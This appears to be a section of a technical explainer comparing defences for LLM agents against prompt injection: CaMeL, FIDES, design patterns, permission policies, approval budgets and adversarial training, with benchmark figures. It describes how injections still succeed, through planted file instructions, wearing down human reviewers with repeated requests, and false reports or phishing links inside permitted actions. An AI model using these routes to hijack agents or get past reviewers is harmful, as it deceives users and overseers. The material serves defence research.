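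CaMeL also needs more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. The increase is larger when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to allow for every window or error that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 over the whole test.

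Web agents are an even harder case because a planning model can only write a program if it knows what each tool does, and it can't know in advance what a button on an unfamiliar website will do. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that earlier systems of this kind had worked only with a small, well-defined set of actions.

### Planning one step at a time with FIDES

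FIDES, from Microsoft, tracks data in much the same way but lets the agent decide each step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label $\ell$ that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Data $z$ made from $x$ and $y$ gets the stricter combination of their labels,

$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y .$$

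If $z$ is computed from $x$ and $y$, it is untrusted if either of them is. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read $x$, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read $y$, only Bob and Carol may read $z$.

FIDES enforces two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send information only to people whom the information's label permits to read it. Some tools need to satisfy only one of the two rules.

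The agent keeps its context trusted by storing untrusted results in variables and passing them along unread. If it reads one, its whole context becomes untrusted, and it loses access to the most sensitive tools. As a compromise, FIDES also lets a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, with only yes or no. An attacker can force the wrong answer but can't pass the agent a new instruction, because the answer is only one bit.

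In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attackers hijacked the undefended agent 152 times. With FIDES and its policies, no attack succeeded after Costa and colleagues discounted three cases that had been scored incorrectly. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 75% to 59% in the workspace suite and from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking. Much of the difference between the suites comes from how many of their tasks require a plan that depends on what the agent reads. The team classified 44% of the banking tasks this way, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

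The proof for FIDES covers data that flows directly into a tool call, but not what an outsider could infer from which tools the agent called, because preventing such inferences would rule out too much ordinary work.

### Six patterns, and who writes the rules

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) collected six ways to build agents so that the untrusted text an agent reads cannot trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each pattern makes the agent less general.

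| Pattern | Restriction | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
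| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted text only as unread variables | Change the value of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the initial choice of action, but not the wording of the reply |

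A customer-service chatbot that only links to orders and settings pages can use the first pattern with almost no loss of function, unlike an assistant that has to act on the contents of an inbox.

Several newer systems have the agent's own model write the rules that code then enforces. Xu and colleagues compared three of them with CaMeL and with their own CapLite, using a static attack on AgentDojo. The table shows averages over their 15 models.

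| Defence | What the code enforces | ASR | Benign utility | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions the model writes and updates | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls planned in advance | 3.12% | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments | 1.54% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
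| CaMeL | The model's program, plus policies written by people | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Rules derived from the tools' descriptions | 0.00% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

When the model wrote its own permissions, its mistakes let attacks through. Progent's permission lists allowed 676 successful attacks and still blocked 25% to 77% of the changes the agent tried to make under attack. With CaMeL, a mistake usually produced a program that didn't run, so the user's task failed but the attacker gained nothing.

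CapLite avoids the problem by not letting the model decide what to allow. The model commits to every change it will make before reading anything, and code rejects any recipient, amount or other target that the user didn't state. This would interrupt the request about Bob's document, because his address appears only in the notes. CapLite would ask the user to confirm the address, and the benchmark counts that as a failure.

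The ranking may change with stronger models and attackers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran an adaptive search against five defences that had stopped nearly all static attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Progent was the only one the search made no progress against. In general, though, when another model checks permissions, the text it reads can mislead it.

### Where permissions run out

A policy may be wrong. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote four checks of increasing strictness and tested them on 33 variants of attacks that worked without the checks, including lookalike addresses and disguised file paths. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, naive checks on the arguments let 18 through, and more careful argument checks let 6 through. The strictest check, which tied permissions to the particular task, let one through. The naive and careful checks performed equally well against attackers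 who didn't vary their arguments, so an ordinary test would have missed the difference.

Even a correct policy can't protect an answer that contains no action. If a hotel review tricks the quarantined model into recommending a bad hotel, the user gets bad advice even though every tool call is legitimate. Likewise, an email can make FIDES produce an empty summary. CapLite controls who receives a message but not its content. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker in full control of the model succeeded in 23.1% of episodes under the strictest check, by methods such as writing a false report or putting a phishing link in a permitted email. None of these actions was in the most severe categories, but the severity scores depend on the tool, and a false report could do far more damage than its score suggests.

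Some requests also let untrusted text determine the plan. AgentDojo includes a banking task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In the LLMbda rerun without policies, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out whatever the file said. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose the actions, even though the program stayed within its plan. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and defers to the content. A policy can still forbid particular payments, but it can't distinguish a legitimate instruction in the file from a planted one if both request actions the user is allowed to take.

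### Users who approve everything

When a policy can't settle a case, the usual fallback is to ask the user. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, and it warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention (both quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*). This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests from a coding agent are presumably harmless. A better test would measure how often users approve a harmful request mixed in with harmless ones.

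An attacker can get past even an attentive reviewer by asking repeatedly. If a reviewer wrongly approves one bad request in ten, an attacker who makes 25 has a 93% chance of getting at least one approved. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer of this quality with no other checks, and a hijacked model carried out a severe action in 92.6% of episodes. They suggest an approval budget, under which software denies all further requests after a set number. With a budget of three, the chance that the same reviewer approves at least one bad request falls to 27%, which is still too risky for irreversible actions.

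Asking the user for approval less often also helps. Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, counted the approvals that agents using OpenAI's o3-mini needed to complete AgentDojo tasks. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48, and FIDES needed about 19. Tracking data, as FIDES does, therefore saves the user work compared with asking every time, although it looks like a disadvantage compared with an agent that never asks.

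Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed 59.1% of tasks without asking the user, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email listing ten chores requires one question instead of ten. Reading the email carefully once may well be safer than approving ten actions by reflex, but a user who vouches for an email with an injection in it removes the protection from every later step. The study assumed that people would catch malicious requests, so it doesn't show how often they would make this mistake.

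### Combining permissions with training

Access control limits what a hijacked model can do, while adversarial training reduces how often the model misuses the powers it still has. Aljumaily and colleagues showed the effect of access control with two real open models, which tried to make the attacker's tool call in 64% and 84% of attacks. The strictest check let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks were static, but the result shows that a badly fooled model can still do fairly little harm.

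Training matters more where rules are hard to write. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that type commands into a computer's shell, where one tool can do almost anything. A check in the style of CaMeL barely changed the ASR, and of the added defences, only a trained model gave a measurable improvement. The check was a simplified adaptation, so the result may not apply to CaMeL itself. Training has also improved. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that the strongest adaptive attack on AgentDojo succeeded 8.8% of the time against their SecPO model, compared with 78.8% against Meta SecAlign. An 8.8% chance of a hijack is still too high for an agent with unrestricted access to a bank account.

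An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures combine. An online shop's agent reads customers' emails and issues refunds, so it must be able to pay out money. Each year it receives 1,000 malicious emails requesting refunds the senders aren't owed. Training cuts the chance that an email succeeds from 5% to 0.1%. Access control limits automatic refunds to $50; without it, a hijacked agent would pay $2,000. The expected loss is $npc$, where $n$ is the number of emails, $p$ is the probability that each succeeds, and $c$ is the loss per success.

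| Protection (all numbers invented) | Success per email | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss | Loss if every email succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | $2,000 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Training only | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Access control only | 5% | $50 | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Both | 0.1% | $50 | $50 | $50,000 |

Training and access control look about equally good by expected loss, but the 0.1% comes from a test, and a new family of attacks could suddenly raise it. The last column doesn't depend on the test, and only access control improves it. The shop could lower that figure further by limiting total automatic refunds per day.

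But the shop can't solve the whole problem by tightening the limits. If it cut the limit on automatic refunds to $5, nearly every honest customer would have to wait for staff. It has to leave the agent enough power to be useful, and within that range the shop relies solely on the model to judge whether a customer is lying about a broken kettle.

Training also reduces the number of bad requests that reach human reviewers. Suppose the attackers all request $2,000 refunds, which now require a person's approval, and the reviewer wrongly approves one bad request in ten. The untrained agent would forward about 50 bad requests a year, and the reviewer would approve five of them, at a cost of $10,000. The trained agent would forward about one a year, so the reviewer would approve a bad refund about once a decade.
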